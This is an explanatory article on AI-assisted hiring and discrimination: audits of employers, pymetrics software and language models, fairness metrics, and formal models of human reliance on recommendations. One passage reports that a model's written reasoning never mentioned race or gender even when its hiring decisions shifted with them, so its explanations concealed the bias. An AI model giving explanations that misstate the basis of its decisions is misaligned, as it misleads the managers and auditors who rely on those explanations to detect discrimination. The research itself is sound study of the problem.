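# AI-assisted hiring decisions and discrimination: what happens when a person reviews the recommendation

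## Where people and AI share a hiring decision, and how discrimination is measured

In AI-assisted hiring, software scores, ranks or recommends job applicants to a person, who then makes the choice. Employers use it mostly for vacancies that draw far more applications than their staff can read. Audits show that employers and screening models can each discriminate when they work alone, and some laws rely on the person to catch the model's errors. Researchers disagree on whether people do. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a résumé-screening experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) described earlier findings on whether people amplify or reduce AI bias as inconsistent.

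Part of the disagreement comes from loosely used terms, so this section defines four of them. In an *unaided decision*, a person decides without seeing any AI output. In an *automated decision*, the model's output takes effect without human review. In an *assisted decision*, a person decides after seeing a model's score, ranking or recommendation. *Human review*, often called "human in the loop", means that a person can accept or override the model's output before the decision takes effect.

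Errors in hiring are hard to undo. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025), a review of 212 publications, describes hiring as a gate that comes before everything else an organisation does with its staff. A rejected applicant has no chance to perform in the job, while an employee with a bad appraisal can earn a better one the next year.

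### From vacancy to offer

Some vacancies begin with a search for candidates who have not applied. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied this step at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 a recommender system has compared the text of each job posting with the text of the CVs and shown the recruiter the 100 CVs it predicts will match best. The recruiter can work through that list or skip it, and either way can then search by hand. The recruiter decides whom to contact, usually between 15 and 25 people.

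The human reviewer has less say in an ordinary application. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual sequence in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. Applicants who score below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter sees their application.

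The ICO's *Key findings* on British employers list screening tools that score CVs and written answers, and others that assess applicants by their performance in behavioural games or psychometric tests. Many employers also start with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything. During screening, people mostly contribute beforehand, by choosing which traits the score should reward and how much weight each one gets.

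The next stage is the *shortlist*, the set of applicants who pass from screening to the person who interviews or hires. The software typically supplies a ranking or a dashboard of scores, and a manager picks from it. A manager who sees only the shortlist cannot hire anyone the software left out. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, the software passes 20 women and 40 men, and the manager hires half of each group, 10 women and 20 men. The manager has hired women and men from the shortlist at the same rate, yet men who applied were twice as likely as women to get a job. To hire equal numbers of women and men while filling the same 30 jobs, the manager would have to hire 15 of the 20 women and only 15 of the 40 men, and still could not consider the 80 women the software removed.

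At the interview, software may transcribe the conversation, score the transcript for skills, or analyse a candidate's language and tone to predict personality. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported a survey in which half of the companies using AI for interviews let it conduct them directly. A manager who conducts the interview can weigh the score against a first-hand impression. The employers who spoke to the ICO tended to use their tools early, before any direct human contact, so people largely decide who gets an offer, but they choose from a pool the software has already narrowed.

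### How often a person looks at a rejection

The most useful recent figures on how common these tools are come from a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals. In it, 27% of respondents reported AI in recruiting and 39% reported it somewhere in human resources, rising to 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees. The survey has clear weaknesses, since SHRM drew the respondents from its own research panel, did not weight the answers, and gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. "AI in recruiting" is also a broad category, and the common uses SHRM lists include writing job postings and scheduling interviews, neither of which involves ranking applicants.

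Companies that sell résumé services to jobseekers publish much higher numbers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US human resources employees, put the share of employers using AI in hiring decisions at 73%. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reported that Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025. The two figures cover different continents, and a poll of staff gives large employers more weight than a count of firms does. Even so, the gap is wide enough to make the vendors' numbers doubtful as estimates for employers in general.

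Polls of hiring managers give very different results on whether people review AI's rejections. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that 65% of hiring managers in the MyPerfectResume poll said AI automatically rejects applicants before human review. Its *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that only 6% in a poll by Resume Genius, another résumé company, said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Wording probably explains much of the difference. For example, a manager who sets a system to reject everyone without a work permit may feel that human oversight is intact, even though no one looks at those applications first.

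News reports can also confuse whether a person reviews the AI's recommendation. In the survey that HR Dive covered, 35% of companies using AI rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage, and another 39% did so only at the start. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* describes the remaining 26% as requiring human oversight for every rejection, while HRD's *AI could run hiring processes by end of 2026, poll suggests* describes them as never using AI to reject candidates. Only the first practice involves human review of a model.

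The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, but *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who sees each candidate's answers alongside a red, amber or green rating. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. One manager can therefore make both assisted and automated decisions in the same sitting. The employers were volunteers and the ICO did not conduct an audit, so its findings don't show what percentage of decisions are made this way, but they do give a reason to distrust percentages based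 on managers' own accounts of how carefully they review candidates.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

Employment law generally recognises two forms of discrimination. Unequal treatment (disparate treatment in the US, direct discrimination in Europe) occurs when an employer treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Researchers test for it by changing only the name on a CV and checking whether the response changes. Unequal effect (disparate impact in the US, indirect discrimination in Europe) occurs when a procedure that is the same for everyone screens out one group far more than another without adequate justification. *Adverse impact* is the statistical part of unequal effect, and means that a procedure selects members of one protected group at a markedly lower rate, whatever the intent. It does not settle a case, because a US employer can defend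 the procedure as job-related and consistent with business necessity, as the National Law Review describes in its account of the federal guidelines.

Jobindex shows how one form can occur without the other. The portal hides names, photographs, birth dates and gender from its recruiters, which makes deliberate unequal treatment difficult. Women were still under-represented among the candidates recruiters contacted, and more so among those the recommender ranked highest. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender may have learned the pattern from older data, produced when recruiters could see names and faces. Such a difference in how often employers select members of different groups, or how highly they rate them, is called a *disparity*, whatever its cause.

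### Measuring a disparity

The simplest measure is the ratio of selection rates. If an employer selects 42 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 0.70. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio above 1 would mean that women were selected at the higher rate. The *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb, flags any group's selection rate that is below 80% of the highest group's rate. It flags the women's rate here, and the employer would have needed to select at least 48 women to pass.

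The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. According to the EEOC's summary, quoted in the National Law Review, other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Researchers use the ratio regardless of its legal standing, but Kaya and Bogers warn that the 80% threshold is only an American convention.

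The four-fifths rule can also flag a small difference in success rates when few applicants are selected. The ICO gives the example of a graduate scheme with about 10,000 applications for 100 places. If half the applicants were women and they won 40 of the places, their success rate would be 0.8%, against 1.2% for men. The ratio of 0.67 clearly fails the rule, although the rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points. Ratios also multiply from stage to stage. If women pass both the screening and the interview at 0.85 times the men's rate, each stage satisfies the rule, but the overall ratio is 0.72, which fails it.

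*Conditional demographic parity* applies the same ratio within a defined pool of candidates, dividing a woman's probability of selection by a man's. Suppose a recruiter looking for electricians contacts 30 women and 60 men from a database that holds 1,000 of each. Across the database, the ratio is 3% to 6%, or 0.50. But if only 150 of the women and 300 of the men are available electricians, the recruiter has contacted 20% of both the women and the men in that pool, and the ratio is 1.

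The result depends on which CVs are in the pool. For their main results, Kaya and Bogers used every CV that was available and online in a given month, so their ratios reflect the mix of vacancies as well as the recruiters' choices. The results were less uniform when they narrowed the pool to single job categories. In childcare, for instance, women made up 63.7% of the CVs, but recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate.

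Unlike either ratio, the *true positive rate gap* takes account of who was qualified, by comparing how often qualified members of each group are selected. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified. An employer selects 40 women, of whom 30 are qualified, and 40 men, all of them qualified. The selection-rate ratio is 1, but the employer selected 60% of the qualified women and 80% of the qualified men, a gap of 20 percentage points. This gap is harder to measure in real hiring than in an experiment, where the researchers can write the qualifications into the CVs, because an employer learns how people perform only after hiring them and never learns how those it rejected would have performed.

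### What people do with the advice

*Automation bias* is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. A manager who only glances at the red ratings before clicking may be an example. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to disregard a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. *Selective adherence* means following the advice mainly when it agrees with what the reviewer already believes or prefers.

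How a reviewer uses a model's recommendations affects how fair hiring is. Accepting all of them has the same result as letting the model decide, while ignoring them all is equivalent to not using a model. A reviewer who follows the model only when it recommends a man can select fewer women than either the model or the reviewer would have chosen alone.

### Fairer than what?

Suppose women's selection rate is 0.90 of men's when managers choose alone, 0.60 when the software's ranking takes effect directly, and 0.75 when managers see the ranking and then choose. A study will find that human review prevents discrimination if it compares the assisted decision with the automated one, and that AI amplifies discrimination if it compares the assisted decision with the unaided one. Both findings are correct, so a study needs to state which baseline it used. An employer deciding whether to buy the software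 needs the unaided baseline, while one that already owns it and is considering dropping human review needs the automated baseline.

If Jobindex had contacted the recommender's top candidates directly, the ratio of women to men, adjusted for the pool, would have averaged 0.699. When recruiters chose from the recommended list, the ratio was 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 they reached on jobs where they skipped the list. Recruiters who checked the list usually also searched by hand, and the ratio for everyone they contacted was 0.854, the fairest of the four. The measured effect of assistance therefore depends on whether "assisted" covers only the picks from the list or everything the recruiter did after seeing it. Recruiters also decided for themselves when to consult the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked, and those jobs may have differed in other ways, so the comparison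 doesn't isolate the list's effect.

Laboratory studies can avoid that problem by controlling what each participant sees. Wilson and colleagues had participants choose candidates with no AI advice, with neutral advice and with biased advice. The neutral condition separates the effect of biased advice from the effect of having advice at all.

The *direction of bias* matters as much as the baseline. It means which group a model or a person favours, and whether that reinforces or runs against existing inequality. If managers alone select women at 0.80 times the men's rate and the model recommends women at 1.10 times the men's rate, managers who move halfway towards the model reach 0.95, which is closer to parity than either. If the model's ratio were 0.60 instead, moving halfway would take them down to 0.70.

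## Audits of employers and of screening models working alone

Whether a manager becomes fairer by moving halfway towards a model's recommendations depends on how much each of them discriminates alone, and against whom. Researchers have mostly measured the two separately. They test employers by sending them invented applications, and they test software by analysing a vendor's records or by giving a language model the same CV under different names.

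### Employers

The usual test of employers is the *correspondence study*. Researchers write fictitious applications with equivalent qualifications, assign each one a name at random, and send them to real vacancies. The names suggest that the applicant is Black or White, or a woman or a man. The researchers then compare how often employers reply to each group. Because the names are assigned at random, any consistent difference in replies comes from the name. The method detects unequal treatment only at first contact, since fictitious applicants can't attend interviews. It also can't fully separate the effect of race from that of other things a name suggests, such as social class.

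Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known audit of employers, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, in 2004. They answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with distinctively Black names and about 9.7% of applicants with White names, a rate 50% higher.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version, with more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four Black-White pairs of applications to each job. This gave them enough replies to estimate discrimination at individual companies as well as across the whole sample.

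Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. The proportional gap is far smaller than in the 2004 study, but this doesn't prove that discrimination has declined, because the companies were all very large and contacted applicants nearly three times as often as the employers in that study.

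The racial gap also varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than about one of them. The gap was more consistent in direction than in size, and their results are compatible with no company favouring Black names.

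Men and women heard back equally often on average, but this average concealed differences between companies, some of which favoured men and others women. The gap in response rates between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

These figures are the best available guide to how large employers behave, but some of the 108 companies probably used screening software, so the figures may not reflect only unaided human decisions. Racial and gender gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran a company's application website. Kline and colleagues took this as a sign that algorithms did not cause the differences between companies, although algorithms could still have contributed to the average gap. Companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps, so how a company organises its hiring may matter more.

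### One vendor's software at 156 employers

Correspondence studies record an employer's reply but don't show how software contributed to it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses software output obtained from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

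Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, the researchers assume that managers seldom looked at anyone the software did not recommend, but they had no data on what managers did. If they are right, the software's rejections were automated decisions, and managers reviewed only the applicants it recommended.

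Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in its own pooled analysis.

But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and they left out positions with too few applicants who had stated their race. They also corrected for the number of positions tested, since some would fail by chance. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.62% showed adverse impact against them. For Asian applicants, the figure was 5.32% of 883 positions.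 Many of these positions were popular, and together they received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants.

Pooling positions can conceal adverse impact. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The software recommends 75 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse job, but 45 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job. Overall it recommends 120 people from each group, a ratio of 1, while the ratio for the finance job is 0.75. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, used a similar example in Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In the actual data, few positions favored Black applicants this strongly, and only 0.5% showed adverse impact against White applicants. Pooling probably concealed adverse impact mostly by mixing the worst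 positions with others that were closer to parity. Even grouping positions by occupation hid it. In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the threshold, although 16.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact.

The 25.87% is a share of applications, although the headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026), in Fortune, applies it to Black applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied for at least one affected position was higher, at 30.70%. The software did not reject all of the applications to these positions. If it had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications, or about 29%. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320 of 115,317, or about 25%.

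The software produced these disparities without seeing a name or a CV, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race. For example, one game uses balloon popping to measure risk tolerance, and she said that someone at the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Training each model on a company's existing staff may also have favoured whichever groups already worked there. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

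The study also has no data on job performance, so it can't show whether an employer could have justified a disparity as job-related, or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. About 62% of applicants did not state that they belonged to one of the four racial groups, and the researchers expect that this made them undercount adverse impact. The results come from one vendor with an unusual product, so they may not hold for software that reads CVs.

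Bommasani and colleagues also looked for *systemic rejection*, when the software recommends an applicant for none of the positions they applied for. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. Chance alone would produce some systemic rejection. If four positions each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four. The researchers calculated a more exact benchmark from each position's own rejection rate, and systemic rejection exceeded it regardless of how many positions people applied for.

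This is probably because the applications weren't really separate. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. When the researchers ran the same analysis on Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which no single vendor screened every application, the rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce.

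The researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But a person applying for a realistic range of positions would need to submit 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Systemic rejection concerns individuals, and it can occur without any difference between racial groups. Some of the people affected may have been poorly suited to every job they applied for. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, disputes the inference from shared software to the exclusion of a whole group. It accepts that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many different algorithms are to all be biased against it, but argues that different algorithms can exclude the group's members in other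 ways. Human review offers little protection against systemic rejection, because a manager who sees only the recommended applicants at one company cannot notice someone whom the same software has rejected everywhere else.

### Language models

Researchers can repeat a correspondence study on a large language model thousands of times at little cost, because the model can read CVs directly. Most of these audits test a general-purpose model with a prompt the researchers wrote, so they describe the model's tendencies rather than how any particular hiring product performs.

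*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is an early and widely quoted audit of three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers added names to 554 CVs, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each description. They tested each model on nine occupations, for 27 tests in total. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

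The racial result depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan used. To reflect the US population, they had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they picked equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in only 22.2%. Both choices are defensible, because the first resembles a real pool of applicants and the second separates race from how often a name appears in a model's training text. Their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports the 85.1% figure but not the reversal.

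Audits of chatbots have more often found bias in favour of women. Wang and Wu (2024) tested ten models in *JobFair* and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit in a Japanese context, cites a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions.

The results for race are less consistent. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured both women and non-White candidates. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues found that leading models also favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

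Part of the explanation may be the age of the models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, matched them to real entry-level job postings, and asked each model whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. The two smallest gaps among the nine are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

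The gender gap also reversed in most newer models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap was 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black names with GPT-4o-mini in 2024. There was no detectable racial gap with GPT-5.4-mini in 2026.

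GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among large employers. Gao and colleagues compare it with a lower figure, 1.6 points, and so describe the model as more biased than the employers. Gao's and Gaebler's teams both suspect that the reversal comes from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. That is plausible, but neither team tested it, and the comparison includes only one model from 2023.

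### Why audits of the same kind of model disagree

Small changes to the prompt can create or remove bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points when the prompt included details about Meta, even though it still told them not to discriminate. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, and came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

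The researchers tried four different instructions against bias. The differences in interview rates reached about 12 percentage points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with particular instructions. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but removing it made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a manager checking those explanations for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

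More recent models can look close to neutral under a simple prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and medical triage. They asked the models for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking, and made 36 comparisons between groups, none of which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than White names, and the margin of error rules out a gap of more than about half a percentage point in either direction. When the models rated candidates from 1 to 5, they gave Black names scores 0.047 points higher.

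These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, the condition in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. They used only 12 basic CVs, and their main estimates average over five models, which can hide differences between the models. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. The near-zero average is good evidence against a large bias shared by all current models, but an employer using a single model with a longer prompt can't rely on it.

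The results of a ranking test also depend on its design. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places from that position alone, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group. The models also gave tied ranks to every set of applications that differed only in the name. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of deliberate caution about race. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, 89% of the models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. Ranking otherwise identical CVs therefore reveals little about how a model would rank a normal, varied pool, so the researchers based their ranking results on applications of differing quality.

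Names are only one way to signal a group, and other signals can lead to different conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares signals such as dialect and explicit labels, in tasks that include legal advice. An audit using just one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. In hiring, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares the same CVs with and without a name. A Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the CV had a name, whether a man's or a woman's, while a Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate a higher one. Comparing only men's and women's names would have missed both effects.

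Averages can also hide large differences in the scores for a single application. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. This is one example from one model, but an employer with a cut-off of 80 would have interviewed one candidate and rejected the other.

A model can influence a manager without giving a score. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language shifted slightly with the name, mostly in the summaries with the most extreme wording. When a language model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions shifted in both directions rather than consistently against one group. A comparison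 of average selection rates could miss this, because unjustified gains for some applicants cancel out unjustified losses for others.

Bias varies in direction and size across both employers and models, so the effect of combining them depends on which employer and which model. A company that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini would have switched from a model that reinforced the usual racial gap among employers to one biased in the opposite direction. A model that favours women would offset the existing bias at some of the companies Kline and colleagues studied and add to it at others.

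## Formal models: why an assisted decision does not inherit the model's fairness

The effect of combining a manager with a model also depends on how the manager uses the model's output, and researchers have formally modeled several ways a manager might use it. This work can explain how a fair score could lead to unfair hiring, but not how often this happens, and each result depends on its assumptions.

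### A weighted average

Suppose a manager moves part of the way from their own judgement towards the model's. If the gap is men's selection rate minus women's, in percentage points, then:

assisted gap = (1 − w) × human gap + w × model gap

Here w is the weight the manager gives the model, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (always following it). The formula is an illustration, not a finding about how recruiters behave.

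Suppose managers have a gap of 5 points in favour of men when they decide alone, and give the model a weight of 0.6. If the model's gap is 20 points, the assisted gap is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20, or 14 points. Human review removes 6 points of the model's bias, but the employer's gap was only 5 points before it used the model. If the model's gap is 0, the assisted gap is 2 points, because 40% of the managers' own bias remains. If the model favours women by 10 points, the assisted gap is −4, which means the decisions favour women by 4 points.

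Opposite biases can cancel out without anyone getting better at judging applicants. In the last example, the gap would vanish if the managers gave the model a weight of one third, and it would be smaller than the managers' own gap at any weight between zero and two thirds.

Errors that favour different groups do not cancel out when measuring accuracy, because every error counts against it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) assumed that, in each type of case, the average error of a person using an algorithm is a weighted average of the person's own and the algorithm's. They proved that if the weights are the same in every type of case, the pair can never be more accurate overall than the better of the two.

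A weight of 0.6 is somewhat higher than people used in one recent forecasting experiment. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then revised it. On average they moved their forecast 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44% towards a human expert's. These figures may not apply to hiring, where researchers have measured reliance on biased models separately.

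### Why the weight varies

Some evidence suggests that people do apply a constant weight. In an experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportions each time, whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. But people probably don't stereotype products the way they do applicants, so a constant weight is a less safe assumption in hiring.

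If the weight a person gives an algorithm varies from case to case, the average weight is a poor guide to their combined error. Donahue and colleagues give the example of a doctor and an algorithm assessing two equally common types of patient. The doctor's average error is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5, and the doctor gives the algorithm an average weight of one half. If the doctor mostly ignores the algorithm where it is better and mostly follows it where it is worse, their combined error is 0.79, which is worse than either alone. If the doctor does the reverse, the combined error is 0.53.

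The weight a reviewer gives the model's advice can also depend on the applicant's group. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) shows that this can make a fair model harmful. Suppose a manager working alone selects 50% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, a true positive rate gap of 10 points. The employer buys a model that recommends 60% of qualified applicants in each group. If the manager follows its advice about men but continues to judge women alone, he or she selects 60% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, and the gap doubles to 20 points.

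A model that recommended 45% of each group would not carry this risk. If the manager followed it only for men, the rates would be 45% for men and 40% for women. If the manager followed it only for women, they would be 50% for men and 45% for women. The gap would fall to 5 points in either case, and it would disappear if the manager followed the model for both groups.

Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A model can't widen the gap, whichever recommendations the person follows, if it meets these conditions:

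- The model's own gap is no larger than the person's.
- For every type of applicant, the model treats members of the disadvantaged group at least as favourably as the person already does.
- For every type of applicant, the model treats members of the favoured group no more favourably than the person already does.

If a model breaks any of these conditions, it will widen the gap under at least one pattern of people following its recommendations. The guarantee also holds when people move only part of the way towards the model's recommendation, even if how far they move varies by applicant.

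This protection has drawbacks. If the manager underrates certain men, the model can't correct the mistake, because recommending them more often would break the last condition. Ge and colleagues showed that it is sometimes impossible for a model to be fair on its own, safe regardless of which recommendations the person follows, and at least as accurate as the person. If the manager is already perfectly fair, the only safe model is one that copies the manager's decisions. The designer also has to know how the manager decides without the software, which an employer could estimate only from records that predate it.

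The researchers tested the idea on criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges began receiving an algorithm's risk assessments in 2002. They used the records to estimate how each judge sentenced without the algorithm and when each judge followed it, then simulated replacing it with other algorithms. An algorithm that was fair on its own made sentencing fairer on average, but less fair for 14% of the 170 judges. An algorithm that met the conditions above made sentencing less fair for only two judges, and by a negligible amount. The researchers assumed that judges would follow a new algorithm in the same way as the old one, so the 14% is a rough figure even for sentencing. The simulation still shows that the problem can arise from realistic behaviour, since the judges whose sentencing became least fair were more likely to follow lenient advice when the defendant was White.

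A manager may also follow a model out of fear of blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses people who suffer an extra personal loss when they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. When the paper's formula is applied to hiring, a manager who considers a bad hire and a missed good hire equally harmful will hire anyone with at least a 50% chance of success. If the manager would also be blamed for a bad hire that the software had advised against, and the blame is as harmful to them as the bad hire itself, the required chance rises to two thirds for applicants the software rejects. The manager would then turn down an applicant with a 60% chance, even if that estimate already accounts for the software's advice.

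Managers are probably blamed more for wrongly hiring someone the software rejected than for wrongly rejecting someone it recommended, because colleagues can see when a hire performs badly but not how a rejected applicant would have performed. That would make managers more reluctant to overturn rejections than recommendations to hire. If the software wrongly rejects more women than men, human review would leave many of those errors in place, even if the managers had no bias of their own.

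### What a reviewer reads into a score

In the theories above, a reviewer decides how far to follow the advice. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, instead assumed that the reviewer treats a score as evidence and combines it with existing beliefs. They found that assisted decisions can be less fair when gender or race is removed from the model's data than when it is included.

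A man and a woman have identical CVs. The reviewer believes that men with this CV outperform women with it by δ points on average, but the true difference, Δ, is smaller. The employer can give the reviewer one of two scores. A *group-blind* score is the average past performance of everyone with that CV, while a *group-specific* score is the average for men or for women separately.

Suppose the group-blind score is 70 and the reviewer believes that men are 10 points better. The reviewer can fully accept that people with this CV average 70 and still rate the man 75 and the woman 65. The score is consistent with the reviewer's belief about the difference, so the gap stays at δ, or 10 points. The weighted average, with a human gap of 10, a model gap of 0 and a weight of one half, wrongly predicts an assisted gap of 5.

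A group-specific score does bear on the belief. In the simplest version of the theory, the expected gap becomes:

(σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the difference the reviewer believes in, and Δ is the true difference.
- σ² is the variance in individual performance around each group's average.
- τ² is the variance of the reviewer's belief about each group's average. It is large when the reviewer is unsure and small when the reviewer is confident.
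- n is the number of people in the data behind the score, half of them from each group.

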